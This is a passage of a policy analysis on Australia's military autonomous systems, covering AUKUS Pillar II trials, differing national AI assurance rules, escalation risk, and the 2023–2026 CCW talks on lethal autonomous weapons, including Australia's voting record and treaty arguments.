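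### AUKUS Pillar II and its trials

Australia develops some of this technology with Britain and the United States under AUKUS, their defence partnership. Pillar I will give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. The Australian Department of Defence lists six other areas under Pillar II: quantum technology, advanced cyber, electronic warfare, undersea warfare, autonomy and AI, and hypersonics. Ministers announce the priorities together, but each country keeps its own forces and budget. On the Australian side, DSTG works with the Navy, companies and the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator, a Defence body that helps turn new technology into equipment. Much of the joint work consists of trials to test whether one country's machines and software work with another's.

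The first AUKUS AI and autonomy trial took place at Upavon in southern England in April 2023. The UK Ministry of Defence reported that more than 70 people took part and that the partners ran their AI on a mixed group of drones, which detected and tracked military vehicles. The partners exchanged models between the three countries' drones and retrained models during flight. In-flight retraining is useful when an enemy changes its camouflage, because a drone can learn to recognise the new pattern without landing. The trial showed that the partners could exchange models, but the Ministry did not publish the models' accuracy before or after retraining, so it is not publicly known whether the exchange improved the drones.

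In July 2025 the partners deployed jointly developed algorithms on an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft for the first time. The algorithms analyse data from the three countries' sonobuoys, floating devices that listen for submarines. The Australian Department of Defence says the algorithms allow forces to find and identify submarines faster than human operators could alone, but it gives no detection times or false-alarm rates. Many false alarms could leave a crew worse off despite the faster detection.

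A military headquarters at the same exercise, Talisman Sabre, directed autonomous aircraft, vehicles and vessels in simulated strikes against a mock amphibious landing in Queensland. In March 2026 the partners tested how quickly they could share drone data through a common command centre on Salisbury Plain, in England.

Maritime Big Play is a continuing series of exercises focused on the sea. In October 2024, operators in the United States controlled machines near Jervis Bay, on Australia's east coast, and operators at Jervis Bay controlled machines off the American coast. In 2025, the partners and Japan used sound to command a large underwater vehicle. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) reported in February that more than 200 people had tested about 30 capabilities on Australia's east coast from late 2025. An Australian one-way attack drone, the OWL-B, struck a distant target. Other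 teams tested electronic jamming and deception equipment, and fitted new payloads to Speartooth, a smaller Australian underwater vehicle.

The latest exercise ran near San Diego from 5 to 25 October 2026 and was to include live firing, according to *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (Luck, 2026). Governments have described all these exercises as successes but have released almost no measurements. Outsiders can learn which systems took part, and occasionally what they hit, but not how many of the 30 capabilities failed.

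Defence ministers announced the first "signature project" on 30 May 2026. It will supply payloads and supporting systems for the partners' UUVs from 2027, and is meant to move this work from trials to deliveries. Under the plan in the UK government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026), each country first develops payloads with a different kind of effect, and the others fit them to their own vehicles. The partners then design and produce new payloads together. They also plan shared standards and common control systems. The missions include surveillance, supply, mine clearance, electronic warfare and strike.

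| System | What the partners or makers have demonstrated | In service by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost Bat | One air-to-air shot and one bomb drop, each with human approval | No; operational aircraft due by 2028 |
| Ghost Shark | Launch of aerial drones at sea | The Navy is receiving vehicles; numbers and readiness are not public |
| Exchange of AI models | Exchange and retraining between drones in flight | No announced operational use |
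| Sonobuoy algorithms | Use on an Australian P-8A in an exercise | No announcement of routine use |
| Signature project | Earlier trials of payloads and controls | No; deliveries due from 2027 |

### How Defence buys autonomous systems

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that Defence partly funds, has long argued that Defence buys too few autonomous systems, too slowly. In its 2019 report *Accelerating Autonomy*, Marcus Hellyer questioned the plan to replace the Army's Tiger attack helicopters with another crewed helicopter and urged Defence to invest in autonomous systems instead. A crewed fleet takes many years to buy and then ties up money for decades, while drones and their software can change within months. The government chose a crewed helicopter, the American Apache, in 2021.

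The Ghost Shark supports ASPI's case. Defence and Anduril agreed in 2022 to share the cost of three prototypes. The first arrived in 2024, a year early, and the order for a fleet followed in 2025. The Ghost Bat's record is mixed, and it shows that small batches and fast tests do not by themselves get a system into service quickly. An officer quoted by the Australian Department of Defence (2025) said that the missile test had gone from idea to execution in nine months. But development began in 2013, so the aircraft will have taken about fifteen years to reach operational service if it arrives in 2028.

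Faster buying also creates more work for testers, who have to check each new batch and software update. ASPI is right that the old process suits autonomous systems badly, but Defence has not published a plan to supply the testers that a faster process needs.

### Shared models under different rules

The partners want to share software, but their governments have different requirements for using it. The American strategy is Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum on AI. The British rules are in *Dependable AI in Defence*, a directive the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024.

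| | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Field AI quickly and remove internal barriers | Make AI safe, lawful and ethical enough for its intended use | Use AI lawfully, with controls in proportion to risk |
| Who answers | A single leader for each priority project | A Responsible AI Senior Officer in each major part of Defence | An Accountable Officer for each AI capability |
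| Testing | Lists testing and certification among possible obstacles to speed | Requires evidence across the system's life | Requires testing, without a published pass mark |

The AUKUS partners differ most in their attitudes to delay. Hegseth's strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. It also aims to put new commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. A separate 2023 US directive still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But an American program manager may be following the strategy by skipping a slow test that a British or Australian official may be required to run.

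Suppose that British engineers train a model to recognise armoured vehicles. An American team retrains it in flight, as at Upavon, and an Australian drone downloads the result an hour later. The British tested only the original model, the Americans may have checked the retrained one only briefly and for their own sensors, and no Australian has tested it. The partners have announced shared technical standards, which let the drone run the model, but they have not published a common standard for deciding whether to use it.

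Australia has to assure the model for its own use, because its Accountable Officer must accept the risks and its commander will give the order, but it need not repeat every test. Britain and the United States could supply their test results and a record of each retraining, and Australian testers could concentrate on local conditions and on what had changed. If a partner kept those records secret, the cautious choice would be to leave the model off Australian weapons. That choice would be hard to defend in wartime, so the partners need to agree beforehand on which records they will share.

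### Deterrence and the risk of escalation

The government argues that these machines would enlarge the force and put fewer lives at risk. Chappell said that the Ghost Bat would add "combat mass" and make crewed aircraft more lethal and more likely to survive. An enemy would have more targets to find, and Australia could lose some of its aircraft without losing pilots. UUVs offer a similar advantage at sea, where damage to a crewed submarine can kill everyone aboard. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) calls UUVs a "force multiplier" that will make the ADF more agile and better able to survive. The UK government expects the signature project to reinforce deterrence.

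Conroy said that a potential adversary seeing a Ghost Bat should be unsure whether it was there to sense or to fight. A Ghost Shark might likewise carry supplies or mines. This deliberate ambiguity may discourage an attack, but it also gives the other side a reason to assume the worst. If a navy finds an unknown uncrewed vehicle outside its port, there is no crew to order to the surface, and the navy may not be able to tell whether the vehicle is surveying the area or starting to lay mines. The danger would be greatest near submarines that carry nuclear missiles, where even a surveillance mission could look like preparation for a first strike.

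Researchers at RAND, led by Yuna Huh Wong, explored such problems in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the game, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. The researchers also suggested that uncrewed forces might deter less well than crewed ones, because an attack on them risks fewer lives. One game cannot show how often such escalation would happen in a real crisis, and its players were not governments.

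Actual losses of drones have been less alarming. China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in 2016 and returned it within days. Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in 2019, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the likely deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Neither drone was armed. The absence of a crew probably made restraint easier in both cases, but it may also have made the drones more tempting targets.

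The government's strongest argument is that the machines spare crews, which holds even if they deter nobody. The claim about mass is still mostly a promise, because ten Ghost Bats will not change the balance of forces in the Pacific. The escalation risk is harder to measure, but Defence could reduce it without giving up much. It could keep armed vehicles away from the most sensitive waters in peacetime and require a new human order before any of them launches a weapon. It could announce the rule on human orders without revealing where the vehicles go, though an enemy might then try harder to cut their communications.

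## Australia's position in the international talks

Australia wants states to settle the rules for autonomous weapons in the CCW and has opposed moving the work elsewhere. Its preference matters because the three main forums reach decisions in different ways:

| Forum | How it decides | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| CCW | Consensus among 128 states | A new protocol binds the states that join it |
| UN General Assembly | Majority vote | Resolutions recommend action, ask for reports or set up treaty talks |
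| Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits | Each state chooses whether to endorse a document | Political commitment only |

In the CCW, consensus means that nobody objects, so one state can block the other 127 through procedure alone. The 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped its general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol. 13 No. 5*.

When a treaty is blocked in talks that require consensus, its supporters can take it to the General Assembly for a vote, as Australia has done. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference chaired by the Australian diplomat Peter Woolcott. Australia, one of the treaty's original sponsors, and other supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote a few days later.

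### What Australia has proposed

Australia's most detailed proposal is a 2023 working paper, *Draft Articles on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Australia submitted it with Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Britain and the United States to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that drafts text on LAWS. The draft would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, including those designed to attack or terrorise civilians, those that would always cause excessive civilian harm, and those designed for attacks that no commander would be responsible for. For other autonomous weapons, states would take precautions such as limiting the targets, area and duration of an operation, training operators and including self-deactivation mechanisms.

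The imagined radar-hunting drone would be legal under these articles if its planners set suitable limits, as would many weapons that target people. The prohibitions add little to existing law, which already forbids using the weapons they cover. The articles would still give reviewers a common list to check designs against. The GGE did not adopt them, so they do not bind any state, including the seven that proposed them.

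On 12 May 2025, Australia spoke for 21 states at General Assembly consultations in New York. In the Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the states called the GGE the "best chance" of an outcome that all states could accept. They argued that a process outside the GGE "would take us backwards rather than forwards". They pointed to its military, technical and legal expertise, and noted that states outside the CCW may attend as observers.

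The 21 states were arguing about where to negotiate and took no position on whether the result should be binding. France, which signed the statement, said in September 2026 that the GGE's next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, so signing was compatible with wanting a treaty. The United States was not among the 21.

*Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS* (2025), by the international campaign Stop Killer Robots, argued the opposite at the same consultations. It praised regional meetings for bringing in countries that take little part in traditional arms control, especially in the Global South.

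In a working paper for the CCW's November 2025 meeting, Australia (2025) wrote that it remained convinced the convention "is equipped to address new weapons technologies", but said that "obstructionist tactics" there "must cease". In a joint paper, Australia (2025) also supported the full participation of observers, including civil society. Australia helps to pay for delegates from countries outside the CCW to attend the GGE. These measures do not remove states' ability to veto decisions.

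The November paper contains little about military AI beyond weapons. In it, Australia acknowledged the REAIM process and mentioned its own submission to the UN Secretary-General's report on the subject, but proposed no new rules.

### Votes and endorsements

Australia has voted for General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons even when its main ally has not:

| Resolution | What it did | Result (for–against–abstaining) | Australia |
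|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023), autonomous weapons | Asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views | 152–4–11 | For |
| 79/62 (2024), autonomous weapons | Set up the May 2025 consultations | 166–3–15 | For |
| 79/239 (2024), military AI | Affirmed that international law applies and asked for a report | 159–2–5 | For |
| 80/57 (2025), autonomous weapons | Urged the GGE to finish its work with a view to future negotiations | 164–6–7 | For |
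| 2026 draft, autonomous weapons | Passed in committee on 29 October | 163 for | Unconfirmed |

None of these votes obliges Australia to support a treaty or change a weapon. The 2025 vote is still informative because the United States voted against that resolution. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) gives the committee total for 2026, which is large enough to make an Australian vote in favour likely but not certain.

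The REAIM summits and the separate American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy cover more than weapons:

| Document | Australia | What endorsing states accept |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action (The Hague, 2023) | Endorsed | People stay responsible for decisions made with military AI; states are invited to write national strategies |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Endorsed | Legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to deactivate systems that misbehave |
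| REAIM Blueprint for Action (Seoul, 2024) | Endorsed | Human control over actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons; safeguards and risk assessment for military AI |
| REAIM Pathways to Action (A Coruña, 2026) | Unconfirmed | Clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training |

The Political Declaration is the most specific of the four, and much of it resembles what Defence's 2026 policy requires internally. It has no penalties, and without inspectors other governments cannot easily tell whether Australia is complying. Support for such documents may be shrinking. About 60 states endorsed each of the first two REAIM documents, but only 35 of the 85 governments at A Coruña endorsed the third. The United States and China attended but did not endorse it.

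### What the GGE agreed in September 2026

The GGE spent three years trying to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase let states work on the contents without first deciding whether they were writing a treaty. From 2024 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a single draft, known as the rolling text, after each round of comments. Opening the final session on 31 August 2026, he told delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

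Some disputes were over short phrases. One part of the rolling text set out measures that states should take "in addition to their legal obligations". In *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots asked the GGE to delete those words because it wanted the measures themselves to become legal obligations. States that wanted voluntary good practice had good reason to keep the phrase.

The GGE adopted its report by consensus early on 5 September. States agreed for the first time on a working characterisation of LAWS. They also agreed that complying with the law of armed conflict requires control and human judgement, and that people cannot transfer accountability to a machine. Delegates described what they had lost a few days later, at a meeting to prepare for the CCW's Review Conference. The transcripts are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*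 (2026). The omissions included:

- requirements that the weapons be reliable and predictable, and that people be able to trace what they did;
- a clear ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit;
- human authorisation of major changes to a weapon's mission or targets;
- new legal reviews after a weapon has been modified;
- any role for ethical considerations.

Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the report mostly restated general rules and lacked the operational guidance that developers and soldiers need.

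An international rule on modified weapons might have required Defence to specify when a retrained model needs a new Article 36 review. The American delegation said the GGE had needed more time to work out when and how states should review modifications.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

States then had to decide what the GGE would do next. In the September debate, transcribed by the United Nations, Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and others wanted a mandate to negotiate. Brazil had earlier spoken for 47 states that wanted to use the report as a basis for negotiations, and Algeria had made a similar call on behalf of the African members. India wanted more time to deliberate. The United States favoured several more years of work, with subgroups for legal and technical questions. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Britain, Japan and South Korea wanted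 the work to stay in the CCW and have broad agreement, but did not ask for a treaty.

Australia did not speak in that debate or in the general exchange the day before. In October, seven states formally proposed negotiating a protocol over 25 days of meetings in 2027. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) lists them as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, offered a slower timetable that ended in 2028.

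The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) had predicted a fight over whether observers such as the European Union could speak. Once the talks began, a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots counted supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

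The majority then gave way in stages to win over Russia and the United States. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the changes:

| When | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates understood |
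| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The final wording still allows a treaty, because states could adopt the finished instrument as a protocol. But any single state can block this, and the mandate no longer lists prohibitions as part of the task. Ziegler (2026) also reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

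### Was Australia an opponent in November?

Press reports in 2026, including a headline in *The Australian*, described Australia as one of the countries resisting a treaty. There is much less evidence that it did so in November. Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames Russia and the United States for the result and does not mention Australia. Delegates negotiated the final wording in private, so there is no public transcript of who argued for which words. Australia did not block the consensus, but neither did the states that had wanted a protocol, so this does not show whether Australia opposed one.

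Australia did not help lead the push for negotiations and, unlike New Zealand, did not put its name to the October proposal. A year earlier, though, it had voted for a resolution that anticipated negotiations. Australia's clearest statement of its view on a treaty is its 2019 position that states need no specific ban for now, which it has not publicly replaced. At least until the government says how it would vote on a binding text, it is fairer to describe Australia as unconvinced than as opposed.

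### The arguments over a treaty

SafeGround, an Australian organisation, coordinates the national branch of Stop Killer Robots. The government and the campaigners disagree on five points.

The government says existing law is sufficient to regulate autonomous weapons, as Defence told Parliament in 2024. Campaigners reply that general rules leave gaps. International humanitarian law does not specify how predictable an autonomous weapon must be, or whether a machine may select people as targets at all. The ICRC wants new law to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people.

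The government is right that IHL applies to every weapon, and a treaty would be no easier to enforce than existing law. But the September talks weakened its case. Even the United States, which is not pressing for a treaty, said that states still had to clarify how the existing rules apply to these weapons. Without agreement, each country's lawyers will decide for themselves, and Austria warned that many different national interpretations could undermine the law.

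The characterisation of autonomous weapons agreed in September largely answers the objection that the definitions are too unsettled to negotiate a treaty. That objection was reasonable in 2019, when nobody could say with confidence which weapons a treaty would cover. The characterisation is still a working text, and the chair had to add an interpretive declaration to it, but negotiators could finish that work during the negotiations, as they do with most treaties.

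A ban on autonomous weapons might lead to more deaths if the systems ever become as capable as the ADF hopes. A machine does not panic or seek revenge, and it can hold its fire without putting a soldier at risk. Many treaty supporters now want a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, so it need not outlaw a drone that attacks only radars. The objection is more serious against a ban on weapons that target people, because such a ban would lead to more deaths if those weapons proved more careful than soldiers. Neither side has published trials that could settle the question, but a treaty could include a date for reviewing the ban.

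Australia's case for the CCW rests heavily on the need for the major powers to take part. Singapore argued in September that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building the weapons stayed outside it. Such a treaty might restrain Australia but not Russia or China. It could also complicate operations with the United States, since the AUKUS partners want to share software.

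Campaigners answer that consensus gives those same powers a veto, so waiting for them may mean waiting indefinitely. Australia did not wait when it joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China have never joined. In its November 2025 paper, it reaffirmed its "unwavering commitment" to ending the harm those mines cause. The treaty reduced the use and trade of mines well beyond its members, but it has also shown the limits of such agreements. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland moved to leave it because they feared a Russian attack.

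A treaty without the major powers would therefore have some value, though less than its supporters hope, and it would be most likely to fail in the crises for which states buy these weapons. States could also pursue a new protocol within the CCW, since Article 8 of the convention allows a majority of members to call a conference to consider one. The Palestinian delegation proposed this in September in case the Review Conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) had also urged states to use a procedural alternative if consensus failed. Australia's response to such a conference would show whether it is committed to the CCW itself or to the consensus rule that gives each member a veto.

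Australia has not publicly ruled out any type of autonomous weapon, class of target or setting beyond what the law already forbids. In *Australia Ignoring Moral Red Lines with Unregulated AI Warfare* (2026), Matilda Byrne of SafeGround argues that the government seems unwilling to place any limits on autonomous weapons. Her claim is much closer to the truth about autonomy itself than about weapons use in general. Taken literally, it goes too far, because Australia must obey international humanitarian law and its officers must follow Defence's internal rules.

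The government could adopt the prohibitions in its own 2023 draft articles as national policy without Russia's consent. It could also publish the limits on targets, area and duration that it expects its commanders to set. These steps would place few new constraints on the ADF, since the government already considers the prohibited weapons unlawful. They would also give Australia a firmer position to present when the GGE begins to develop its instrument.
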